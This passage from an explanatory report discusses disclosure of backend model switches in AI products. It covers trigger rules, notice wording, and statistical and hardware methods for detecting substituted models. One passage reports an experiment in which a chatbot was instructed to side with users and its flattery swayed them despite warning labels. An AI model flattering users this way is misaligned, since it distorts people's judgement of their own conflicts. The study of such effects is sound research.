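- A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
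- A change to another part of the system, such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing, would require an entry in a log within a set time.

They describe their numerical limits as illustrations. They also accept that companies could tune a model to the reference tests while it changed in other ways. They expect resistance because the scheme would raise costs and reduce flexibility. Current practice falls well short of the scheme. Of the seven companies in their sample that offered both a chatbot and direct access to models, none disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

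Facchini wants suppliers to announce changes and name the model version in every response, with a new audit after each change of model. Suppliers have so far preferred voluntary notice periods. In their documentation, OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and Anthropic promises 60 days, but none of the contracts that Facchini reviewed guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. In the only two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six.

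Some users have made similar demands. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts on X from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for accountability, a category that includes disclosing and explaining major model changes, and 12% asked for fair notice or an adequate replacement. The campaigners were unusually attached to one model, so these figures can't show what most users want.

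The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act*, a March 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models. If one covered model was built on another, even through an online connection, its public disclosures would have to link to the other model's. The link would show what a model was built on but wouldn't tell users that it had changed. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, the bill's supporters include the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the entertainment union SAG-AFTRA and the nonprofit Mental Health America. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation said that transparency gives companies a reason to compete on safety and privacy.

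### Four possible triggers

Anyone who favours disclosure still needs a rule for when it's due. The table shows how four possible rules apply to a routine update from one LLM version to the next, two real switches, and the invented service.

| Trigger | Google Translate | Cursor's Composer 2 | Routine version update | Invented service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model change | Catches it | Catches the new model, but reveals Kimi only if the notice must name the base | Catches it; over-reports if users would see no difference | Catches it |
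| A change in the kind of component | Catches it | Misses it, if one LLM replaced another | Misses it, even if it brings new errors | Catches it |
| A new or changed risk to users | Catches it, because hidden text can alter a translation | Probably misses it, unless a supplier's origin counts as a risk | Catches it only if the provider finds a new risk | Catches it, because the model can invent text |
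| A measured change beyond a set limit | Probably catches the switch, but may miss the weakness to hidden text | Probably catches better coding; misses Kimi | Depends on the test and the limit | Depends on how the provider counts failures |

A duty to report every model change requires the least judgement, and CISA's guidance on software bills of materials already takes this approach. But the duty would also have to specify what a notice must include. Cursor announced Composer 2 without naming its base model, so a rule that only covered when to give notice would have made no difference.

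It is also easy to tell when the kind of component has changed, and a provider can't easily argue that an LLM is the same sort of thing as a translation model. This trigger would lead to unnecessary disclosures if the provider used an LLM only for a minor job, such as recognising which language a text is in. Its larger weakness is that it covers only the first switch to an LLM, so the provider could make every later replacement without telling users.

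A disclosure trigger based on new or changed risks resembles the FDA's test for medical devices and comes closest to what users need to know. But it relies heavily on the provider to look for those risks, since a company that never tests for invented text can honestly report that it has found none.

Measuring the change seems more objective, but the result depends on what the provider measures. Ferrario and Hatherley propose taking several measurements at launch, repeating them after each update, and telling users when the distance from the original results passes a limit. A simple way to calculate the distance is to add up the sizes of the changes, whether they are rises or falls.

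In the hypothetical service's test, serious mistranslations fell by 18 per 1,000 sentences, invented content rose by 5, and answers in place of translations rose by 4. The distance is 18 + 5 + 4 = 27, so users would get a notice if the limit were 20. If the provider measured only total failures, which fell from 30 to 21, the distance would be 9 and users would not get a notice.

The method can also over-report. If a model cut mistranslations from 30 to 9 and made no new kinds of error, the distance would be 21, and the provider would have to notify users even though they had nothing new to check. Ferrario and Hatherley allow for this by letting harmful changes count more than improvements.

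Whether a routine update requires a notice can also depend on the instructions used. If the limit were a loss of 20% of previously correct judgements, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would require a notice with one set of instructions but not with the other. No limit helps with dangers that the tests leave out, such as hidden instructions.

### Which trigger suits whom

The arguments favour notifying end users when the change creates or alters a risk. Most will read very little, so each notice should give them something to do, such as counting the instructions in a discharge sheet. Providers may not look for risks, or may play them down, so they should also have to give notice whenever an LLM replaces a task-specific model for the product's main task. If users can't act on a warning, as with a patient who doesn't read the original language, the provider should fix the problem or keep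 the old model for that use.

Business customers have more reason to want a record of every model change, including changes of supplier, before the change takes effect. They have tests to repeat and contracts to check, and a change that the provider considers harmless may break a rule the provider doesn't know about. The record should include test results for each kind of failure. This assumes that the customer has a person or program to read the record, and that the model supplier tells the provider about its updates. If models began to change every week, customers couldn't retest each time and would do better to retest only when a measurement passed a set limit, though they would still need to know about every new supplier.

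Suppose the translation service's supplier updates the model six times in the year after the switch, and one update makes it leave out warnings about side effects. If the provider discovers this, end users get two notices, one for the switch and one for the missing warnings. Business customers get seven log entries. A small clinic with nobody to read the log also needs the two notices.

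## Writing and delivering the notice

A provider that decides to announce a switch must also choose who gets the notice, what it includes, when it arrives, where it appears and what readers can do in response. A bad choice on any of these can make an honest notice ineffective.

### Who gets it

The people who need the information are often not the easiest to reach. If the invented translation service emails the holder of a clinic's account, the message may go to an IT manager and never reach the bilingual nurse who checks discharge sheets. The provider can ask each business customer to name someone who checks translations, and can also show the notice in the product, where the nurse works.

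It can also spare people notices that don't concern them. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a public page about models the company is withdrawing from developers, promises an email to customers actively using the affected model. The translation service can't narrow its list for a first switch, since everyone uses the same model. But if a later update affected only Haitian Creole, the service could write only to customers who translate into that language.

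The provider can't contact patients, but it can offer clinics a line to print on each sheet, such as "Software translated this page. Call us before you stop or change a medicine because of it." A person should translate that line into each language, because the model might get the warning wrong too.

### Telling people that AI is involved

Providers have some reason to fear that a notice will reduce users' trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learnt that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as adding that a person had reviewed the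 output, didn't prevent the loss. According to the journal that published the work, trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory (OBHDP, 2025).

Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. This should be a bigger concern for a company like Cursor than for the translation service, whose users can't see the switch in their browsers.

Most of the examples involve people who might seem to have taken a shortcut. Users of a translation website already expect a machine, so they may well react less strongly to hearing about a new one.

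An older field experiment found that disclosure had a much larger negative effect. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, each randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human caller. According to the published abstract, chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it was just as competent.

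This was a highly scripted sales call at a time when few people had used a capable chatbot. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less, and disclosing later in the call also reduced the loss. Late disclosure may suit a seller, but a clinic that hears about a new model after using it for a month can no longer prepare for the change.

There is only poor evidence that a simple AI label helps users catch errors, a benefit for which a provider might accept some loss of trust. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to rate eight health posts, four true and four false, all written with GPT-4. Posts appeared at random with or without a red label saying they were AI-generated. On a five-point scale, the label lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones by about 0.7. The researchers suggest that readers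 took the label as a sign of objectivity. They acknowledge that in most earlier studies AI labels lowered people's opinion of a text, so the rise for false posts may not hold elsewhere.

Labels can also shift trust from AI-generated content to human-made content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated by those images. But the labels also made them more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images.

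More specific warnings have done slightly better. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no banner, and others saw one of three throughout the conversation:

- "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured.
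- A warning that the chatbot might agree with users "even when you are wrong" lowered trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. Both are small effects.
- The same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being had similar effects on trust.

Participants believed the warning to some extent, but the flattery still influenced them. None of the banners made them less sure that they had been right in the conflict, or reliably more willing to apologise or make amends.

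A nurse who is told that a translation model adds instructions can compare the translation with the original, whereas someone told by one of these banners that a chatbot flatters people has nothing to check its praise against. That is a good reason for a translation notice to name the error and say how to check for it, much as the FDA advises device makers to describe a change and the device's current performance. None of these experiments tested such a notice, so they don't show whether it would help nurses catch more errors.

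The provider may also want to explain why it switched. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a study in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. A provider that switched to save money shouldn't invent a more attractive reason, but it could leave out the real one, since users don't need to know it to check a translation.

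### Telling people which model it is

Much less is known about the effect of naming the model. Researchers do not seem to have tested how telling users of an existing product the names of the old and new models affects their trust or the errors they catch. The closest evidence comes from two studies of invented models.

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese chatbot's honesty and good intentions less, by 0.26 standard deviations, but rated its competence the same. The two versions changed participants' minds about equally. Naming a model's origin may matter to customers who want to avoid certain suppliers, but it is therefore unlikely to make readers more careful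 with the output.

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people in the UK a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. The main comparison covers 173 people who also saw energy ratings, which were better for the three-star model. The 68 who chose that model gave it a median satisfaction score of 5.33, while the 105 who chose the five-star model gave it 6.00. Participants picked their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a name ending in "mini" could make users less satisfied with unchanged output.

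For the translation service, the case for naming the model therefore still rests on business customers' need to check their contracts.

### When it arrives

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o shows that a widely announced change can still be too abrupt. On 7 August 2025 the company presented GPT-5 on a live stream, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. According to Wu, GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users lost a way of working, others felt they had lost a companion, and the lack of warning made it worse. Within three days, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. He called the sudden removal of models that people relied on in their work "a mistake".

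Altman also said that ChatGPT would start to show which model was in use, but there were still complaints about safety routing the following month.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% did. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all belonging to people who cared enough to use the campaign's hashtag, and the figures show only a correlation. But they fit the view that people minded having no say as well as having a different model.

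OpenAI handled the final retirement more carefully. On 29 January 2026 it gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT already had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Developers using the chatgpt-4o-latest version through OpenAI's programming interface had 91 days' notice of its retirement. Business customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

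It makes sense to give more time to people who have more to rebuild, and they can include paying subscribers who have built their jobs around a chatbot without writing any code. Platformer argued that everyone should get at least several months. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about new models, recommends keeping established models available during a transition where possible.

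The time a clinic needs depends on how much it has to test. If the new translation model adds text to 5 of every 1,000 sentences, a clinic that checks 100 sentences has about a 60% chance of seeing no added text. It would have to check about 600 for a 95% chance of seeing any. At one sentence a minute, that is ten hours of a bilingual nurse's time, which most clinics would have to spread over several weeks. The website's casual users have nothing to test, so they can learn of the change on the day it happens, unless the law requires earlier notice.

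### Where it appears and how often

People quickly stop noticing a repeated warning. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Within a day, a nurse would probably stop noticing a permanent banner above the translation box.

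One solution is to show the warning only where it matters most, for example on text that mentions medicines. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after an explanation of the labelling policy. A reader might therefore trust an unmarked tenancy agreement more than before.

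The translation service could compromise by showing the full line beside a user's first few translations and beside any medical or legal text, with a small "Check this translation" link everywhere else. The line belongs next to the output, where the reader can act on it, rather than at login, when there is nothing to check yet.

Readers also miss fine distinctions. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, participants correctly identified the stated source of a comment 82.2% of the time, and some confused different mixtures of human and AI writing. Many more readers would misunderstand a notice that depends on knowing the difference between a neural translation model and an LLM.

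Business customers need something they can search later, so a public schedule suits them better than a banner. UiPath, a company that sells software for automating office work, publishes one for the models it rents from suppliers. It lists the old model, the replacement, the date and the products affected. Each change moves through four stages:

1. **Announced:** UiPath has confirmed the date, but the replacement may not be available yet.
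2. **Migration open:** Customers can move to the replacement.
3. **Action required:** The date is close or has passed.
4. **Deprecated:** UiPath has removed the old model.

OpenAI's page for developers has similar tables. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and at least three months for specialised versions, but warns that it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It can also retire any model faster for safety or legal reasons. A provider that builds on a preview model therefore can't promise its own customers much more than two weeks' notice.

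Both pages clearly describe what will happen and when, but neither lists how the new model's mistakes differ from the old one's. Each customer has to find that out alone, even if the provider has already tested for it.

### What readers can do about it

A notice is much more useful if it comes with a choice. OpenAI lets large business and educational customers turn on some older models for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. UiPath recommends that customers test the replacement before switching, but on the final date it switches them automatically, even if they haven't tested it.

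The default matters because many customers will miss the message, as many of the developers in Kim's study seem to have. If the translation service moved every clinic on 2 March, most might first test the new model on real patients. If clinics stay on the old model until they choose to move, a missed email does less harm, and no patient's text goes to a new company before the clinic has had time to object.

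A clinic that delays switching, though, may be keeping the worse translator, since the old model made more serious failures in the provider's test. The provider also has to pay to run two models. A fixed end date limits both problems, but a clinic that ignores every message will then switch without having tested the new model. The provider can check its records for clinics that haven't tried the new model and phone them before the deadline.

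Clinics that object to the supplier should be able to leave without paying for the rest of their contract. For users of the free website, a link to the old version for a few months would be enough, since they can go elsewhere.

### Three notices for the translation service

Suppose the invented service plans its switch for 2 March 2027. From that day, the website shows this line beside the translation:

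> Since 2 March, a large language model has translated your text. It can add sentences, so check important translations against the original. **What changed?**

The link leads to a short page with the test results, the old version and a statement that another company now keeps the text for 30 days. The line leaves out the supplier's name and the accuracy figures because most readers will spend only a few seconds on it.

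The clinics get a longer message on 1 February:

> **Subject: Please test our new translation model before 31 May**
>
> On 2 March we will start using Model G, a large language model that we rent from [supplier]. Your account will stay on our old model until you change it in Settings, or until 31 May at the latest. You can test the new model from today. We ran both models on 1,000 sentences from typical customer documents. The old model made 30 serious mistranslations and the new one made 12. However, the new model added text that wasn't in the original 5 times and answered the text instead of translating it 4 times, while the old model did neither. The test was too small to compare languages, so we suggest trying the new model on at least 600 sentences from your own documents. [Supplier] receives the text and keeps it for 30 days, so please remove patient details first. When you check a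 discharge sheet, please count the instructions in the original and in the translation. If you don't want the new model, please tell us by 31 May, and we will end your contract and refund the unused months. Please forward this message to the people who check your translations.

The subject line contains a request for action and a deadline, so an IT manager who reads only that line knows that someone must act. The notice lists the three kinds of failure separately because a total would hide the two new ones.

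The third notice is for software. It combines some of the fields of a software bill of materials with the test results:

```json
{
  "date": "2027-03-02",
  "service_version": "8.0",
  "change": "model_replaced",
  "old_model": "Model T 4.2",
  "new_model": "Model G",
  "new_model_version": "unknown",
  "new_model_type": "large language model",
  "text_recipient": "[supplier]",
  "text_kept_days": 30,
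  "failures_per_1000_sentences": {
    "mistranslation": {"old": 30, "new": 12},
    "added_text": {"old": 0, "new": 5},
    "answered_text": {"old": 0, "new": 4}
  },
  "old_model_available_until": "2027-05-31"
}
```

A hospital's software could read this entry and alert the privacy officer whenever "text_recipient" changes, or hold back an update until someone has recorded a new test. This works only if the provider uses the same field names every time. Because the entry lists the model's version as "unknown", a careful customer would repeat its tests now and then even if no new entry appeared.

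### The same change in four words

The wording "Now improved with AI" would leave out almost everything a clinic could use, though a marketing department might prefer it because it is shorter and perhaps better for sales.

| "Now improved with AI" | The three notices | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Now" | The date of the switch | A clinic can find the sheets it translated after the change |
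| "Improved" | Fewer mistranslations, but some added text | A nurse knows what to look for, and has no reason to check less |
| "With AI" | A large language model | The old model was AI too, so the word doesn't identify the change |
| No mention of other companies | The supplier's name, for business customers, and how long it keeps text | A privacy officer can check the clinic's contracts |
| No choice | Test the new model, keep the old one for a while, or leave | The reader can act on the news |

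Adding the words "large language model" would not fix the vague version. The European Commission considers the statement "this system uses LLMs" insufficient by itself even to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

Mistral, a French AI company, gave users a thin notice in September 2026, when its release notes announced that it would move them to a new chatbot interface in phases from 14 September. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) was already asking the chatbot the same questions every day when Mistral moved the study's account on 27 September. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, its average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its average confidence from 4.05 to 2.92.

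Mistral had documented the models behind the old "Think" mode but didn't name the one behind the new version, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the shift came from a new model or new settings. Anyone who had used the chatbot for regular ratings would have had a break in their data, which they could have dated only roughly from the release notes.

The translation service could test its line by giving bilingual volunteers a practice discharge sheet with one added instruction, showing the line to half of them, and counting how many in each group find the addition. If the line raised the share from 30% to 50%, a test with about 90 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the line made no difference, the provider would need better wording or a feature that highlights text with no match in the original.

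## How outsiders can check which model is running

A duty to disclose backend switches does little if outsiders cannot detect them. A provider that hides a switch then risks almost nothing and may win customers from a competitor that disclosed its own. A reliable check would also help honest providers, because customers sometimes suspect a switch when nothing has changed.

Detecting whether a service has changed since last month is easier than identifying the model it runs, because a customer can compare new outputs with saved ones. Most research deals with identifying the model. It grew out of worries that companies reselling access to a named model might secretly run a cheaper one.

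### Asking the product

The simplest check is to ask the product which model it uses. The answer depends on the model's training and on the provider's instructions, so it can be wrong even if nobody intends to deceive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an audit from the University of California, Berkeley, put such questions to four open models hundreds of times. The models gave only general answers, such as the name of their family or developer. When asked about their size, or whether they were compressed copies, they gave the right answer less than 5% of the time. An instruction that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, often made them name the wrong company.

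Newer models are somewhat better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact name. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misstate their origin mostly claim to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so an answer naming one of these companies, including Google Translate's description of itself, deserves extra doubt.

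A translation service should respond to "Which model are you?" by translating the question. If it answers instead, that is some evidence that the service now runs on an LLM, though the customer can't trust the model name it gives. A correct translation is only weak evidence against an LLM, since the provider may have added a filter.

### Reading identifiers

A model's name in technical data is better evidence, as with the Kimi identifier in Cursor's traffic. Some model suppliers also return a code called system_fingerprint with each response. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* that this code typically changes when the supplier replaces the model. They studied ten gateways, which pass customers' requests to many companies' models, and counted the different codes that appeared during a 25-turn conversation.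 They also recorded how much of the earlier conversation the system could reuse from storage, which drops when a new model has to process everything again.

A company in the middle can remove or change any of these details, and customers of the invented translation service never see them.

### Repeating the same 100 sentences

A provider can hide a model's name much more easily than a change in its translations. Suppose a clinic sends the same 100 sentences from its discharge sheets to a translation service every week. The old neural model's output is stable, so for months at most 1 of the 100 translations differs from the previous week's. In the first week of March, 63 differ, though the provider has announced no change.

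Seeing 63 changes in a week is very strong evidence that something affecting many sentences has changed. If each sentence independently had even a 5% chance of changing by accident, the clinic would essentially never see that many. But this doesn't prove that the provider replaced the model, because one small edit to the software around the model can alter many translations at once. To investigate the cause, the clinic has to look at how the translations differ.

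| What changed in the 63 translations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Straight quotation marks became curly | New formatting after translation |
| Sentences are joined or divided differently | A change in how the service splits the text |
| Formal "you" became informal "you" | A new setting or a new model |
| The wording differs throughout, and two translations contain added phrases | A new model, quite possibly an LLM |

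Even the last pattern wouldn't show which model the service now uses, who supplies it or whether it is worse. To judge quality, the bilingual nurse would have to compare the 63 old and new translations with the originals, preferably without knowing which were old and which were new. The clinic could then ask the provider a precise question, giving the week of the change and a few examples.

If none of the 100 translations changes in a week, the clinic could still have missed a change that affects up to about 3% of sentences. The service might also store its translations and keep returning them after a switch. The clinic can guard against this by translating a second set of sentences once at the start and repeating a few of them only when it suspects a change.

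Exact comparison works only against earlier answers from the same service. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling in two open models and sent 100 questions to several companies that hosted them, the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Small differences in hardware and software probably caused the mismatches.

Some inputs reveal a change much better than others. *KBF* (2026) uses obscure factual questions that a model answers the same way each time, including questions it reliably gets wrong. A clinic could keep any sentence that the service always mistranslates the same way as a test, because a new model is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

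Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short inputs after which two next words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which word it produces. They recorded 50 responses to each of up to five such inputs, then collected three new responses per input every day. Over 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 commercial services. One of these changes is confirmed in the hosting company's public log, which shows that requests for one Mistral model had begun going to a different, larger one. Checking a service every hour would cost about 52 cents a year.

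### Comparing outputs that vary

After the switch, the clinic's weekly check stops working. Suppose the new LLM picks among likely words at random, so about 60 of the 100 translations differ from the previous week's even when nobody has changed anything. A count of 63, which was alarming in March, is now normal. The clinic needs to know whether the service's usual range of translations has changed, and it can't tell that from one translation per sentence.

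Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for this problem:

1. **Collect two sets of outputs.** The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference, several times each. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts and about ten outputs per prompt. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.
2. **Choose a measure of similarity.** They lined up two outputs for the same prompt and counted the positions at which both had the same character or piece of text.
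3. **Calculate the distance between the sets.** They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity within each set to the similarity between the sets.
4. **Run a permutation test.** The tester mixes all the outputs together, divides them at random into two new sets and calculates the distance again, perhaps 1,000 times. If few of the random divisions give a distance as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

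The formula for the distance is:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different outputs from the reference, y and y′ are two different outputs from the service, and k is the similarity between any two outputs. If both sets come from the same model, outputs from different sets should be about as similar as outputs from the same set, so the result is close to zero.

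Suppose, for example, that the service has two acceptable translations of "Take with food", A and B. In April the clinic requests ten translations and gets A eight times and B twice. In May it gets A twice and B eight times. For simplicity, let k be 1 if two translations are identical and 0 if they aren't. Within each month, 29 of the 45 pairs match, so k averages 0.644. Between the months, 32 of 100 pairs match, so k averages 0.32. The distance is therefore 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.65.

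Of all the ways to divide the 20 translations into two groups of ten, only 2.3% give a distance that large. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the clinic has fair evidence of a change, even though both wordings had appeared before. Similar shifts in other sentences would make the evidence much stronger.

If the clinic runs the test every week with a 5% threshold, it can expect two or three false alarms a year from an unchanged service. A 1% threshold would reduce that to about one every two years, but the test would miss more real changes.

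### How well the statistical tests work

With an average of ten outputs per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It detected complete replacements more reliably. Among 13 models, it detected every swap except some between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three quarters. A first switch from a task-specific translator to an LLM probably changes the output more than most of these swaps did, which is encouraging for anyone trying to detect one.

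In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial Llama services run by nine companies and found that the output of 11 differed from that of the versions Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar. A difference doesn't prove that a company substituted another model, because compression or a badly implemented setting could also cause it. Still, only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters the output.

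Cai and colleagues got worse results when a provider mixed models. When a compressed copy wrote 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. A provider that sends a small share of requests to another model could therefore easily avoid detection by this test.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a fingerprinting program to check 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers. The program asks a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. The researchers also tried the program and model equality testing on services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was running. The program was right 96% of the time. Model equality testing was right 88% of the time. It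 missed 18.67% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of the services running the advertised model.

The researchers' most important result for a clinic is that Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprints matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. They suspect that the resellers ran the right model but gave it less time to reason. Even when the fingerprint matches, then, the model's answers still need to be checked.

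Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a very cheap test that asks a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some answers more often than others, and this pattern differs between models. With five questions asked 50 times each, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for four models that the researchers studied closely, and each test cost 5 cents or less.

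However, the test often raised an alarm when the model was the same and only the instructions had changed. For instance, telling DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase triggered an alarm at least 99% of the time. This is a serious problem for anyone testing a finished product, because the provider nearly always adds its own instructions. A properly working translation service would also translate the question about colours instead of answering it.

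In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to ignore such harmless differences. They run their own copy of the advertised model and use it to calculate how improbable each response from the service is. Settings such as the temperature tend to shift these probabilities across the whole batch, so they adjust for that shift. They then count the responses that are still extremely improbable, which another model may have written.

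With 200 responses, the researchers wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider substituted 10% of its responses, they caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test cases. After they adjusted model equality testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it caught none of the 10% substitutions they tested.

The new method has limitations too. In long responses, it almost never detected one deployment of an older version of the advertised model, even when that version produced a quarter of the responses. It also usually flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions. And it needs the advertised model's files, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model like GPT-5.

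### Missing references, partial releases and terms of service

The invented provider trained its old model itself, so no outsider has a copy to test against. A clinic can show that something changed only if it saved outputs before the switch to compare with new ones.

Identifying the new model is a little easier if its supplier sells access to the public. *AgentProv* (2026) notes that a supplier's official service can act as the reference for a closed model. The clinic could send its sentences to several likely suppliers and see whose translations were most similar to the product's. But it would have to guess the provider's instructions to the model, and the right supplier might not be among those it tried.

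The official service used as a reference can also change. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested official services on four dates about two weeks apart and found that their behaviour varied. It warns that testers who rely on old reference samples may accuse a company of switching models when it was the official service that changed. Testers who want to identify a model should therefore collect samples from the product and the official service on the same day. A clinic looking for a change over time has to use old samples, so it can't tell a new model from an update to the same one.

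Providers often release a new version to a few accounts first. If the translation service moved 10% of its accounts to the new model in March, a single clinic would have a 90% chance of noticing nothing. If ten clinics pooled their results, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one had the new model. If the provider instead sent 10% of everyone's requests to the new model, about 6 of the clinic's 100 translations would change, which would be noticeable because at most 1 changed under the old model.

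Testing may also violate a provider's terms of service, which can forbid automated requests, reverse engineering or the publication of test results. A clinic that sends 100 sentences a week by hand is unlikely to run into trouble, but a researcher who sends thousands might lose their account. Business customers can ask for a contract term that allows regular testing and lets them share the results with other customers. Free users depend on researchers to do the testing, and the provider could block those researchers.

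### Hardware attestation

All these methods infer the model from its behaviour. Hardware attestation can instead provide cryptographic evidence of what the computer ran. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In outline, it works like this:

1. The processor loads the program and the model's files into the protected area.
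2. It calculates a hash of them, the short string that changes if any part of a file does.
3. It signs a report containing the hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer put there.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the hash with a published one and sends text over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

Cai and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests running at once, the system produced about 3% less text per second, and the first word arrived about 16% later. That slowdown seems acceptable. Purely mathematical proofs would not need special hardware, but they are far too slow. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such method takes several minutes to produce a proof for a medium-sized model.

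If the translation service published one hash for the model and another for the surrounding software, a clinic could tell a backend switch from a formatting change, which it can't do reliably with any of the behavioural tests. The supplier could still keep the model secret, since a hash doesn't reveal a file's contents. For the same reason, the clinic couldn't learn from the hash what the model was trained on or how often it invents text.

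The main obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate. After the switch, the rented model runs on its supplier's machines, so the supplier would have to offer attestation and the provider would have to pass the reports on to customers, who would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The method therefore suits a provider that wants to prove it is honest, or one whose customers or regulator insist on proof.

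### What auditors and regulators could obtain

An auditor with access to the translation provider may not need statistics. The model supplier's first invoice would show roughly when the provider began renting the model. Release records would show which accounts moved to it and when, and routing logs would show which model handled each request. The auditor could also ask the provider to keep a copy of the old model for a year, and could run both models on the same discharge sheets with the same settings.

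Providers can also give auditors the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which contain much more information than the finished text. Every hour for more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services and recorded the probabilities for the first word of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned these probabilities, and a translation website normally shows none.

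Some regulators can demand information that researchers can't. FDA investigators can inspect a device maker's file on a change, and the FTC can demand documents from a company it is investigating. Under Article 74 of the EU's AI Act, authorities will be able to examine the documentation and data behind high-risk systems, and sometimes the source code. That power would apply to the invented service only through its clinic version, if at all.

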